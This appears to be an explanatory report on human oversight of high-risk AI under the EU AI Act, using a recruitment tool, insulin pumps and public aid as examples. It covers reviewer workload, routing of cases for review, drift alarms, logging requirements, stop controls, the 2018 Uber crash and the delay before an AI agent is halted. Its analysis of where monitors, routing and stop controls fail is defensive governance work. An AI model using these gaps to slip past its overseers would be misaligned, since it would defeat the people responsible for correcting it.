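| Real-time | Check single outputs, and correct or stop them before they do harm | A strong applicant whose CV the tool misread | A bias that looks reasonable in each separate case, and errors in cases they have no time to open |
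| Systemic | Study results over days or weeks, then retrain the tool, redesign it or change how staff use it | Scores that drift downwards for one group of applicants | Rare errors that disappear in an average, and harm done before the pattern emerged |
| Compliance | Compare the system's use with laws, contracts and internal rules, and order corrections | A pattern that amounts to unlawful discrimination | Problems that nobody reports, and bad decisions that break no rule |

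Gaube and colleagues work through their own hiring example, in which an AI system scores recorded video interviews. The system first transcribes the answers, and it makes more errors when the sound is poor, especially if the applicant's first language is not English. The hiring manager gets a warning when the audio is poor or the transcription error rate is high, and can ignore the score and assess that applicant independently. A technician monitors fairness measures across all applicants and can stop the scoring. Compliance officers judge whether a reported problem is a fairness problem.

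The layers work only if these people talk to each other. A manager who corrects a garbled transcript without reporting it helps one applicant, but the technician needs to know about the error to look for others. When Gaube and colleagues wrote down who did what in the hiring case, they found that two designated overseers might each rely on the other, so that neither took responsibility.

One person can work in several layers of oversight, and in a small firm probably will. If the employer cannot spare someone other than the process operator to oversee in real time, Baum and Laux suggest having an independent person review the aggregate results or check compliance.

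### Should a person approve every output?

AESIA usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk uses, even when the system takes many actions. It advises against a human on the loop because a fully automated action may affect someone's fundamental rights in a way that is hard to reverse. Baum and Laux, by contrast, would sometimes prefer a well-prepared person with a working switch.

This disagreement is partly about definitions. AESIA defines on-the-loop oversight as intervention after the action. Baum and Laux also include a person who can step in beforehand, and they agree that a later audit cannot change a decision already made. AESIA's objection is therefore a good argument against after-the-fact review, but it does not apply to the employer's overnight hold.

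There is still disagreement about whether compulsory approval makes people examine what they approve. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised crossover study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. The clinicians were trained and made the diagnoses themselves, so putting an expert in the loop clearly does not remove automation bias. The figure does not show whether they made more errors overall with the AI than without it.

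*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes a formality when reviewers persistently receive more material than they can handle, at least where outsiders can easily produce more of it and the reviewers or their organisation are accountable for errors. Recruitment fits this description fairly well, since applicants can now use AI to write applications in bulk.

AESIA illustrates its advice with an insulin pump and a system for granting public aid. They turn out to need different arrangements.

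AESIA's oversight guide uses the example of an insulin pump. The system proposes the next dose, a doctor validates or adjusts it, and the patient then fills the pump with that amount. A companion guide describes the pump as delivering insulin automatically (AESIA, 2025). AESIA offers its examples as teaching aids, not specifications, but the two guides in effect describe different devices. A doctor could approve an occasional dose, but if the pump adjusts delivery day and night, the doctor would have to be available at every adjustment, and a late approval might be as dangerous as a wrong dose.

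Gaube and colleagues describe oversight of a real automated system differently. The patient, or a parent, oversees it in real time by responding to alarms and comparing the readings with how the patient feels, and can override a suggested dose or switch the automation off. Clinicians adjust the underlying settings and review the data every quarter, or sooner after an incident. In Baum and Laux's terms, the patient or parent holds a switch, and the clinicians work before and after the event.

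Trials suggest that automatic insulin delivery can work well. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pools seven randomised trials of one such system in type 1 diabetes. The system kept patients' blood glucose in the target range for 11.75 percentage points more of the time than standard therapy did, or nearly three more hours a day. The effect was similar by day and by night, when a patient is least able to supervise. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial of a fully automatic system in 26 adults on dialysis, whose blood glucose was in range 52.8% of the time, against 37.7% under conventional therapy. One patient had an episode of severe low blood sugar during the automated period, at a time when the algorithm was not operating.

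These trials did not compare automatic delivery with a doctor who approves every dose, so they do not directly refute AESIA. They also do not show that nobody needs to watch. *Closed-loop systems* lists five trials with 432 participants in all. The automation ran for 93% to 97% of the time in four of them and 71% in the fifth. Participants had seven episodes of severe low blood sugar with the automated systems and six with the comparison treatments. They had four episodes of ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin, with the automated systems and none with the comparison treatments. These numbers are too small to settle anything, but I would want somebody to check the pump's alarms without waiting for more cases.

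**Public aid.** AESIA's guides also differ on this example. In the oversight guide, an official validates each family's award against its economic and social circumstances. In the companion guide, the system itself decides who gets aid and how much. Both versions are high-risk, because the European Commission's service desk classes as high-risk even systems that only recommend a benefit decision to a case handler. The difference still matters to a family that the system wrongly refuses.

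AESIA's advice is much stronger here, because an award does not have to be made within minutes, an official can read the file, and a family may never discover that a refusal was a mistake. Having an official review each decision before it takes effect gives someone a chance to catch the mistake, but it also delays correct awards to families who need the money. An authority might therefore let the system release clear, modest awards at once and require an official to decide every refusal or reduction. However, reclaiming a mistaken payment from a family that has already spent it can also do harm.

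When deciding who oversees each system, at what point and with how much time, it seems useful to ask how much harm a delay would do and whether anyone would notice a mistake in time to undo it. The high-risk classification isn't enough to decide this, because it applies to both systems.

### How many cases two overseers can review

By this test, recruitment resembles public aid. A day's delay does little harm, and a wrong rejection tends to stay hidden, so the employer has good reason to want a gate. The problem is the time a gate requires. All figures in the following calculation are illustrative.

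The two overseers have 720 minutes a day between them, or 36 seconds for each of the 1,200 applications. If a proper review takes four minutes, they can review 180 applications, or 15%. Reviewing all of them would take 4,800 minutes a day, so the employer would need 14 overseers.

*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, treats this as a queueing problem. Its measure of load is

ρ = λ / (cμ)

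where λ is the number of cases that arrive in a given period, c is the number of overseers and μ is the number of cases each can handle in that period. For the employer, ρ = 1,200 / (2 × 90), or about 6.7. Once ρ reaches 1, the expected wait grows without limit. Here 1,020 more applications would join the backlog every day, and the overseers would soon be under pressure to click faster.

*SARC* gives an organisation in this position four options: add overseers, send them fewer cases, block the type of action altogether, or refuse by default anything nobody has reviewed. The last option needs care in recruitment because, while things usually stay as they were when an AI agent does not act, an applicant who never hears back has in effect been rejected.

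Suppose the employer keeps its two overseers and sends them fewer cases. The number of errors they catch is then

errors caught = all errors × share of errors in the reviewed cases × catch rate

where the catch rate is the share of errors that overseers notice among those they review, which the employer has to measure by testing them. The table assumes 60 errors a day and a catch rate of 70% for a four-minute review.

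| How the overseers spend 720 minutes | Cases reviewed | Errors among them | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four minutes each on a random sample | 180 | 9 | About 6 |
| Four minutes each on cases chosen by risk, containing half the errors | 180 | 30 | 21 |
| Four minutes each on cases chosen perfectly | 180 | 60 | 42 |
| 36 seconds on every case | 1,200 | 60 | Unknown |

Overseers who spent 36 seconds on every application and noticed just 11% of the errors would still catch more than those who reviewed the random sample. To beat *routing*, which means choosing cases for review by their risk, they would have to notice more than 35%. The employer should test what share of errors overseers notice at that speed before assuming that fewer, slower reviews are better.

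With routing as good as in the second row, 39 errors still get through. Overseers review nine of these without catching them and never see the other 30. If they also wrongly reverse one in ten of the 150 correct recommendations among the 180 routed cases, they create 15 new errors, and the net reduction in errors falls from 21 to six. Perfect routing would let two people catch as many errors as 14 people reviewing everything, which explains its appeal to an employer, but no real system will achieve it.

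### What routing needs

An employer deciding which cases to route to a human reviewer needs some sign that the tool's recommendation may be wrong. The tool's score alone is not enough, because a low score rates the applicant and not the tool's reliability. Gaube and colleagues list more useful signs, including validated confidence estimates, broken domain rules, disagreement with an external benchmark, and differences between the training data and current cases. For CVs, these might mean a file that the software could not fully read, a foreign qualification, or a rejected applicant who meets every stated requirement. The employer should also weigh the harm an error would do, and so have people review more rejections than recommendations to advance.

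The software then has to hold each routed case until an overseer decides it. If the email goes out while the case is still in the queue, the routing achieves nothing. *SARC* makes the general point that a review is too slow if the wait is longer than the time someone has to undo the action.

The threshold for routing must leave some slack. An employer that routes exactly 180 cases a day has ρ = 1, and its queue will grow even though reviewers have enough time for that many cases on average, because cases arrive unevenly and some take longer than four minutes. Under *SARC*'s assumptions about random arrivals and review times, the average wait would be 33 minutes at 170 routed cases a day and nine minutes at 150 (illustrative figures). A half-hour wait could matter very much to someone with an insulin pump, though it hardly matters to a job applicant.

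With 150 routed cases, the overseers have time to review about 30 more. They should draw these at random from the cases that the tool did not route. Otherwise, the employer will learn only about errors in the routed cases.

### When the system is confidently wrong

The simplest routing method sends overseers the cases about which the tool is least confident. This works as long as the tool is wrong more often when its confidence is low. If confidence is unrelated to error, routing is no better than a random sample, and the overseers catch about six errors instead of 21. If the tool is most confident where it is wrong, so that only three of the 60 errors reach the overseers, they catch about two (illustrative figures).

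This could easily happen in recruitment. A tool trained on past decisions in which managers rarely hired people with career breaks may reject such applicants with high confidence. A second AI model used as a check would probably reject them too if it was trained on the same decisions. *Flow-by-Flow* describes a similar dilemma in screening AI output: an AI screener introduces its own errors, while human screeners use up the review time that screening was supposed to save.

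Routing can also give false reassurance. In their radiology case, Gaube and colleagues warn that clinicians who rely on AI to prioritise scans may be wrongly reassured when it fails to flag an abnormal one. Recruiters might similarly assume a rejection is sound if the tool does not send it for review, although this shows only that the tool did not rate the decision as uncertain.

The employer can reduce the danger by routing some cases on facts that do not depend on the tool's confidence, such as every rejection of an applicant who meets the stated requirements. The random sample helps find unforeseen faults, but slowly. To illustrate, suppose 20 of the 60 daily errors are confident rejections of people with career breaks, none of which the tool routes. A random sample of 30 of the 1,050 unrouted cases each day would include about 11 such errors in a month of 20 working days, and the overseers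 would catch eight of them. In that month the tool would have wrongly rejected about 400 people with career breaks. A systemic overseer who compared rejection rates might find the problem within days, if someone had recorded career breaks.

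## Building monitoring and logs across the system's life

A *log* is an automatic record of events during a system's operation. People can seldom reconstruct an event that the software did not record at the time, so the employer and the software company have to decide early which facts to record, such as career breaks.

A measurement also has to reach somebody who can act on it. The table gives one possible plan for the recruitment tool. Its thresholds are illustrative because the AI Act sets none.

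| Stage | What to measure | Who sees it | What triggers action | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Which harmful errors the planned logs would reveal | The provider's designers | A serious error that would leave no trace | The provider adds the missing record or changes the design |
| Validation | Error rates on test applications, overall and by group | The provider's testers | More than 5% wrong overall, or more than 10% in any group | The provider withholds the release |
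| Deployment | Error rate on the employer's own applications, before any result takes effect | The overseers and the head of recruitment | A rate clearly above the one the provider stated | The head of recruitment delays the launch, and the provider investigates |
| Operation | Errors in a random audit of 180 cases a day, plus other signals | The overseers, and whoever studies results over weeks | 18 errors in a day, or 65 in five days | The head of recruitment holds rejections and informs the provider |
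| Change | Errors of the old and new versions on the same applications | The provider's testers, then the overseers | A rise of more than two percentage points in any group | The provider withholds the update |
| Retirement | Undecided applications, and logs that people may still need | The head of recruitment | Any undecided case, or any log that staff cannot open without the tool | The employer decides the cases by hand and exports the logs |

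ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard on logging, makes risk the main basis for choosing which events to log. According to its introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. During design, the software company should therefore start from the errors it most fears and make it easy to add events later.

Validation provides a baseline error rate, but the company measured its 5% figure on its own test applications. If the tool is wrong for only 3% of this employer's applicants, its error rate could rise to 5% and still look normal (illustrative figures). The employer can measure its own baseline by running the tool alongside its existing procedure for a few weeks without acting on the tool's recommendations.

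An update can change what a score means, so each log entry should identify the software version that produced the score. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in compliance with the AI Act, treats logs without this information as deficient. If errors rise in the week of an update, the version number helps the employer tell whether the cause is the software or a new kind of applicant. The employer should also log its own changes, such as a new job description or a higher pass mark, because these can cause errors too.

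Retiring a hiring system creates a problem if the logs are on the software company's servers, because a rejected applicant may complain after the employer's licence has ended and its staff can no longer open the records.

### Signals from a system in use

**Input drift** is a change in the data that a system receives. Suppose the employer starts advertising abroad, and the share of applicants with foreign qualifications rises from 10% to 25%. Software can detect this within a day or so, because doing so does not require knowing which recommendations were right. But input drift is only a reason to look more closely, because the tool may still read the new diplomas correctly.

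**Performance drift** is a change in how often the system is wrong. It can happen even if the applications look the same, for example because the job now needs a skill that the tool doesn't assess. To measure it, the employer needs to know what the correct decisions were. Interviews can't show this for rejected applicants, because they aren't interviewed, so the employer has to audit a random sample that includes them.

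An average can hide a high **subgroup error rate**, the share of wrong recommendations within one group of applicants. Suppose 60 of the 1,200 daily applicants have career breaks, and the tool gets 20 of them wrong, along with 40 of the other 1,140. The error rate is 33% for people with career breaks and 3.5% for everyone else, but the overall rate is still 5%, so an alarm on the overall rate would not go off. The employer needs a separate count for each group it has reason to worry about, and small groups take longer to assess.

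**Uncertainty signals**, such as the share of low-confidence cases, also affect workload if the tool routes uncertain cases to the overseers. As an illustration, the employer might set a trigger at 170 routed cases a day, just below the 180 that the overseers can review. Above that number, it has to add overseers or hold back results, whatever caused the rise. A fall in uncertainty doesn't necessarily mean that the tool has become more accurate, because it may be giving wrong results with high confidence.

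The **override rate** is the share of reviewed recommendations that overseers reverse. It is easy to collect but also easy to misread. In an illustrative case, overseers review 180 recommendations, of which 30 are wrong, and reverse 21. The override rate is about 12% whether they corrected 21 errors or corrected five and wrongly reversed 16 sound recommendations. A rate near zero could mean that the tool has improved or that the overseers have stopped reading. It deserves attention if an audit shows that the tool is still making mistakes.

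### Why an engineer's dashboard is not enough

Software that detects drift usually reports to engineers. An engineer at the software company might see on a chart that the distribution of one input has shifted, and open a ticket to investigate next week. Meanwhile the overseers continue to confirm rejections, because nothing on their screens has changed. They can stop the employer's emails, which the engineer cannot do, but they do not know about the shift.

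appliedAI Institute's *Human Oversight*, an engineering guide to Article 14, connects automated tracking of drift to two things that overseers must be able to do: understand the system's limits, and intervene. The guide limits the scope for automation mainly to collecting metrics and supporting information, and leaves interpretation, decisions and intervention to people. It adds that those people must be ready to act on what the tools show them.

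A useful message to the overseers would describe the fault in terms of their own task, such as "Since Monday the tool has read some foreign diplomas as no qualification, so open the original file." From this they would know which cases to distrust and how to check them, whereas they would learn very little from "Input 14 has shifted." The message should appear beside the affected applications, since an overseer with a full queue will not search for it elsewhere. The employer also has to decide who may pause all rejections of applicants with foreign diplomas, and who covers for that person on holiday.

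### How long an alarm takes to detect drift

Random variation makes it hard to tell quickly whether a system has become worse. As an illustration, suppose the employer audits 180 randomly chosen cases a day and the auditors find every error in them. The tool's error rate then rises from 5% to 8%.

At 5%, the auditors should find nine errors a day on average, but they will often find six or twelve although nothing has changed. A common way to avoid reacting to such variation is to set the alarm three standard deviations above the expected number:

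alarm level = np + 3√(np(1 − p))

where n is the number of audited cases and p is the normal error rate. For one day, this gives 9 + 3 × 2.9, or about 18 errors.

| | One day | Five days |
|---|---|---|
| Audited cases | 180 | 900 |
| Expected errors at 5% | 9 | 45 |
| Standard deviation at 5% | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Alarm level | About 18 | About 65 |
| Expected errors at 8% | About 14 | 72 |
| Chance of an alarm at 8% | About 19% | About 82% |

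After the change, the auditors should find about 14 errors a day, which is below the daily alarm level, so on most days the alarm will not go off. Over five days, the change raises the expected total from 45 to 72, which is above the five-day alarm level of 65. Adding up several days helps because the extra errors grow in proportion to the number of cases, while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number.

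The delay is therefore about five working days. In that time the tool gives 480 wrong recommendations, 180 more than at the old error rate. The exact delay depends on when the employer calculates the five-day total. If it does so every evening, the expected total passes 65 on the fourth day after the change. If it does so only on Fridays and the change happens on a Wednesday morning, the first week's expected total is 61, and the alarm will probably not go off until the following Friday, after eight working days.

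The employer could react sooner by accepting more false alarms. With a daily alarm at two standard deviations, or 15 errors, the chance of an alarm on any given day after the change is about 47%. False alarms would occur roughly once in 27 working days, compared with about once in 240 at three standard deviations. This seems worthwhile for recruitment if the first response is mild, such as holding the day's rejections until somebody has looked at the errors. The employer could wait for the higher threshold before suspending the tool.

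Auditing 180 cases a day at four minutes each would take all 12 hours that the two overseers have, so somebody else would have to do it. Four minutes may also be too short. If the auditors found only 70% of errors, and the employer lowered the five-day alarm level to match, the chance of detecting the change within five days would fall to about 60%. Auditing 30 cases a day would take only two hours a day, but covering 900 cases would then take 30 working days.

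### What the AI Act requires, and what the Omnibus changed

Article 12 requires that a high-risk system "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over its lifetime. According to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, the system must be able to record events relevant to identifying situations in which it may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, to the provider's post-market monitoring, and to the deployer's monitoring. Broadly, a substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose.

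Article 12 does not specify what a recruitment tool must record to serve these purposes. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the logs must include the period of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. *ComplianceAtlas* checks every high-risk system's logs for six fields that it treats as mandatory, including an operator's identity. These fields are sensible, but Article 12 does not name them. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* more accurately states that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record, and suggests drift detection as one way to support post-market monitoring.

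*ComplianceAtlas* also counts logging only a sample of cases as a gap. The employer can reasonably audit 180 of the 1,200 applications, but the tool should log them all, or most decisions will have no record if a fault appears later.

Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs that are under its control, and Article 26(6) places a similar duty on the deployer. Article 19 sets a minimum of six months, but the period suited to the system's purpose may be longer. A job applicant who suspects discrimination, for example, may take more than six months to learn how the employer treated similar applicants. But the logs contain personal data, and data protection law does not allow an employer to keep them indefinitely just in case.

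A log is of little use until somebody examines it, so logging depends on the monitoring duties of the deployer (Article 26(5)) and the provider (Article 72). In the drift example, the employer would discover the rise to 8%, but only the software company could find out whether its other customers had the same problem. Their contract should specify which figures the employer sends, how often, and who responds to an alarm.

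The Digital Omnibus postponed Articles 12, 19 and 26 along with the other high-risk rules but did not change their wording. It did amend Article 72, and the Commission must now issue guidance on the post-market monitoring plan, including a template, by 2 September 2027, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amending text. That leaves providers of recruitment tools three months to use the guidance before their duties begin.

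There is some doubt about when Article 72 itself applies. The Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 72 is in a different chapter. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* states that obligations which the amendments do not specifically address keep their original dates. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks new legislation, lists Articles 72 and 73 as applicable since 2 August 2026 to the providers of certain regulated products with high-risk AI. (Article 73 covers the reporting of serious incidents.)

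The earlier date probably has little practical effect for recruitment. Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, has been postponed, so Article 72 seems unlikely to cover any recruitment tools before December 2027.

Another amendment makes it easier to calculate subgroup error rates. To check whether the tool makes more mistakes with one ethnic group, the employer may need data on ethnicity, which the GDPR specially protects. The new Article 4a allows providers and deployers of high-risk systems to process such data exceptionally, to the extent strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not be sufficient. They must also restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. They may not pass the data to other parties, so the employer could not send the software company a file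 of applicants' ethnicities. It could probably send the resulting error rates if nobody could identify an individual from them. Article 4a does not oblige deployers to look for bias.

### What the draft standards ask of logs

Two draft standards would make Article 12 more concrete. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for AI logging in general. prEN 18229-1, from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), builds on it for the purposes of the AI Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June 2026 that neither was finished, though the international standard had reached its final draft. The text of the European draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (CEN, 2026), had gone out for comment on 28 May. Catalogue entries for the two drafts give publication dates in mid-2027.

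By December 2026, the European Commission had cited its first harmonised standard under the Act, which Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) identifies as EN 18286, on quality management rather than logging. A provider that follows either logging draft is therefore not yet legally presumed to comply with Article 12.

In the international draft, a log entry combines components such as the time, the source, the type of event, the data and an indication of severity. The draft gives a user's override as an example of an event. It groups the triggers for logging into ordinary operation, automated monitoring (which includes model drift and unwanted bias) and human oversight. The provider must also document why it chose its criteria for relevant events, how often it recommends monitoring those events, how human controllers interact with the system, and what happens if logging fails, for example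 because the memory is full.

Under the European draft, the provider must decide how much traceability the system needs, based on the harm the system could do. If the harm is irreversible, the provider must keep logs until people can identify the harm and attribute it to its cause. For a job applicant who never learns why the employer rejected them, that could be much longer than six months. The draft also defines an event broadly enough to include an expected change that does not happen. A review that nobody carried out before a rejection email was sent could therefore count as an event, and it may be the most important one for oversight.

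The European draft defines traceability under Article 12 in terms of the system. The logs should let an authority or the provider verify that the system was working as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. A system could pass this test even if its overseers had no time to read anything.

### What an intact log can prove

Suppose the recruitment log shows that the tool rejected an applicant at 17:40, an overseer confirmed the rejection at 17:41, and the email went out at 18:00. Cryptographic checks show that nobody has altered the entries. The applicant asks whether a human could have stopped the rejection. Nobody can tell from the log, because it does not record whether the overseer was allowed to reverse the recommendation or how many other cases were waiting.

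*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) examines what a record must contain to establish a yes-or-no finding about a particular event, such as whether a human could have intervened. It argues that the record needs both a classification that connects the recorded events to the relevant legal category and the relation on which the answer depends. To show that somebody could intervene, the record must connect the decision to a person who had the authority to intervene at that moment, and to a period in which they could have used it. A log that omits these cannot establish the finding, even with proof that nobody has altered it.

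For the recruitment tool, this would mean recording who was on duty as overseer, what that person could do without a manager's approval, when they opened the application and when the result became final. The log should also show how many cases were waiting, because the time between opening an application and the final result can overstate how long the overseer had to review it. If 100 rejections arrive in one overseer's queue at 17:30 and the emails go out at 18:00, each case appears to have a 30-minute window, but the overseer has only 18 seconds for each (illustrative figures).

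Janssen presents these contents as necessary but not sufficient. A record may contain every required field and still be false, and an overseer with plenty of time may still decide badly. The criterion also does not cover fairness, which is a property of many decisions taken together.

The paper describes a planned experiment in which three panels of experts would try to answer the same questions from different records. The first panel would see a plain log of actions, the second would also see how the events relate, and the third would see the relations and the legal categories. If the first panel did as well as the third on questions about relations, the criterion would be wrong or trivial. As of July 2026, Janssen had not recruited the participants and had no results.

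The central point does not depend on the experiment, since a log cannot prove something it neither records nor implies. How often this matters in practice remains uncertain. Janssen accepts that the criterion may be trivial if the records organisations already keep include the necessary information. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company whose logs did not include it. The company set up logging for its AI tools in about 32 person-hours, but the logs identified only the customer organisation, not the individual overseer. To add the overseer, the company would have had to change how users log in and how the system records events, which might have raised privacy concerns.

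*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* goes further than Janssen and argues that logs of system events alone do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together on high-risk decisions. It proposes that logs also record transfers of authority, the points at which oversight takes place and who made the final decision, and illustrates this with an invented hiring process. These additions are useful, but the claim about Article 12 is hard to derive from its wording, which requires logs to identify human verifiers only for remote biometric identification. Janssen argues more cautiously that a plain log may satisfy at least part of Article 12 and still fail as evidence of effective oversight under Article 14. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) also treats logging and oversight as separate duties. The employer's strongest reason to record authority and time is therefore that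 it may have to show that its overseers could have acted.

These records would also reveal a lot about the overseers, including how long each one spends on a case. A manager could use these times to press slow overseers to work faster, which would damage the oversight the log is meant to document. The employer could reduce this risk by showing individual times only to the person who studies the results over weeks, and giving managers only team totals.

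## Building the means to override and stop, including for AI agents

An overseer who notices an error needs a way to act on it. Article 14(4)(d) and (e) list several ways, and people often call all of them "override", although each needs different engineering. In the recruitment example, an overseer might keep an application away from the tool, ignore the tool's recommendation, replace it, undo its effects, or stop the tool.

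### Five ways to intervene

**Declining to use the system** happens before it produces any output. The head of recruitment might decide that only people will assess applicants for senior posts. The employer then needs a way to process applications without a score, and it may not have one if its applicant database rejects interview invitations while the score field is empty. Recruiters who have not compared applications by hand for two years may also have forgotten how, even if they are allowed to work without the tool.

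**Disregarding an output** means deciding as though the tool had not produced it. The overseer must be able to record a decision without first responding to the recommendation, and the software must not apply the recommendation if the overseer does nothing. A score can still affect the outcome after the overseer has disregarded it. For example, if an overseer marks a low-scoring applicant as worth interviewing but the software sorts the interviewers' list by score, the applicant could end up on a last page that no interviewer reaches.

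**Overriding an output** means replacing it with a human decision. The overseer needs permission to do this in both the policy and the software. The software also has to hold the action, so that no other program can send a rejection while the overseer can still override it. An override can still come too late. If the email program collects its list at 17:55 and an overseer overrides a rejection at 17:58, the screen may show "override saved" while the applicant still gets the rejection at 18:00. A nightly copy from the tool's own database could also restore the old recommendation.

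**Reversing effects** is necessary once the output has changed something. The employer can restore a database record to its earlier state (a rollback), but it cannot unsend an email, and the applicant may have accepted another job before the apology arrives. For each kind of action, the designers need to know whether people can undo it, only compensate for it, or do neither. The software should pause before any action that nobody can undo.

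Rollback also requires a record of what followed from each output. Suppose a faulty update causes the system to misread foreign diplomas for three days. Restoring the database to its earlier state would erase the decisions made on all 3,600 applicants during those days. If 10% of them have foreign diplomas, the employer needs to reopen only 360 cases (illustrative figures). It can find those cases only if the log includes the type of qualification and the software version.

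**Halting operation** stops the whole system. The control should work even when the tool does not respond, so it should not depend on the tool's own software. It also has to stop actions already waiting in other programs and confirm that they have stopped. The employer then needs a fallback service. If it halts the tool for five days and its two overseers together review 180 applications a day by hand, 5,100 applications will be left, which would take them 28 working days to review (illustrative figures). The employer should arrange in advance to borrow recruiters or extend closing dates, or its managers will be reluctant to halt anything.

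People may also fail to use a stop that works. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man who got trapped in an escalator at a station near Boston. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider five months later, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. The button was there both times, but two cases cannot show that the campaign made the difference.

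Perez also used two language models to classify 1,213 reported incidents of harm from AI. Nobody stopped the system in 972 of them. In 340 of these, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but either legal or institutional authority (506 cases) or technology (126 cases) was missing. For the most autonomous systems, the missing element was usually technology (30 of 35 cases), though only six of those 30 cases involved software agents. These shares depend heavily on Perez's decision to count harmful content such as deepfakes as lacking legal authority. They still give an employer reason to check separately whether the stop control works and whether the person beside it is allowed to use it.

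### Why a safe state differs from switching off

The AI Act requires that a high-risk system be able to halt "in a safe state" but, as Perez points out, does not define the term. In engineering, a *safe state* is a condition in which a halted system causes no unacceptable harm. Switching everything off achieves this for some systems, but usually not for a medical device that keeps a patient well.

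If the dosing software in an automated insulin pump fails, a patient with type 1 diabetes may develop ketoacidosis if the pump stops delivering insulin, or low blood sugar if it keeps repeating the last dose. A better design stops calculating new doses, returns to a steady rate that a clinician set in advance, sounds an alarm, and lets the patient give or suspend insulin by hand.

Even this state is not safe in every situation. If the patient's blood sugar is already low when the software halts, the steady rate could lower it further, so the pump should suspend delivery for a while. If a broken glucose sensor caused the failure, the pump cannot detect whether blood sugar is low. The patient or a parent then has to take a reading and decide, which at night depends on the alarm waking them. The manufacturer therefore has to define a safe state for each condition in which the software might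 halt, and decide who or what takes over.

Industry has long dealt with this problem. Halting a chemical plant abruptly can cause the gas release that the halt was meant to prevent, so operators shut the plant down in a planned order. Perez notes that machinery standards likewise distinguish an immediate cut in power from a controlled stop that removes power only at the end.

In recruitment, a safe state might mean that no rejections go out, the applications remain intact and the closing dates are postponed. If somebody switches off the tool but leaves the email program running, the rejections already in the queue will still go out. If they switch off both and do nothing else, applicants will never get an answer.

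According to *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025), the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200:2024 provides a basic framework of principles, characteristics and approaches for achieving and improving the controllability of automated AI systems. That should help a design team ask the right questions, but an insulin pump manufacturer cannot use a general framework to determine which delivery rate is safe for which patient. The specification is also not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so following it creates no legal presumption of conformity.

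### The Uber crash of 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to intervene if it failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The technology is now old, but the case shows in unusual detail how a company can give someone the job of oversight without equipping them for it.

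The operator had working controls and could take over by steering, using either pedal or pressing a button. She therefore had causal power, one of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions.

She had much less help knowing when to use it. *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* (Bus & Motorcoach News) quotes NTSB findings that the software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Fortune (2019) reported that the software's design did not allow for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. According to Smart Cities Dive, the software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. An alarm at that moment would have left even an attentive person very little time to understand it and brake. The car's factory-fitted automatic emergency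 braking did not operate while Uber's software was driving.

A camera inside the car showed the operator looking down towards her phone for an extended period. The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to monitor the road and the automated system because of this distraction. It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks inadequately, overseeing its operators ineffectively and not doing enough to counter automation complacency, the loss of attention that sets in when a system usually works. Uber had earlier cut the operators in each test car from two to one, which the NTSB found had increased the demands on the remaining operator.

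The operator was also at fault, but Uber had made her attention the fallback for a hazard its software was not designed to handle, and had then done too little to sustain that attention. The company later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the pedestrian and triggered braking more than four seconds before the original impact. If Uber's claim is right, a change to the design would have helped more than a better stop control.

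ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, makes a similar assumption about drivers. It defines controllability as the ability to avoid harm "through the timely reactions of the driver". *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) objects that this definition presupposes an attentive driver, an assumption that does not suit highly automated cars, and proposes rating the vehicle's own ability to fall back to safety instead. For any system with an overseer, it is worth asking what happens if the overseer is not paying attention.

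### How many actions pass before an agent stops

An *AI agent* carries out a task through a sequence of actions that it chooses itself, often with software tools. Suppose the employer replaces its recruitment tool with an agent that reads applications, writes to applicants, books interviews and updates records. It acts every two seconds. An overseer needs 90 seconds from an alert to a completed stop, including the time to read the alert and decide whether it is genuine. Then

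actions before the stop = delay ÷ time between actions = 90 ÷ 2 = 45

All figures for this agent are illustrative. Ten such agents running at once would take 450 actions in 90 seconds. The 90 seconds begin only when the alert appears. If the monitoring software takes five minutes to detect the fault, the total delay is 390 seconds, and a single agent takes 195 actions in that time.

If an agent acts every two seconds, an overseer who takes 90 seconds to stop it lets 45 actions through. A faster overseer would help, but even one who needed only 30 seconds would let 15 through. The employer will usually gain more by limiting what the agent can do. For example, 45 rejection emails do harm if the agent sends them, but none if it only saves them as drafts. If the email program accepts no more than one message a minute from the agent, at most two can go out in 90 seconds.

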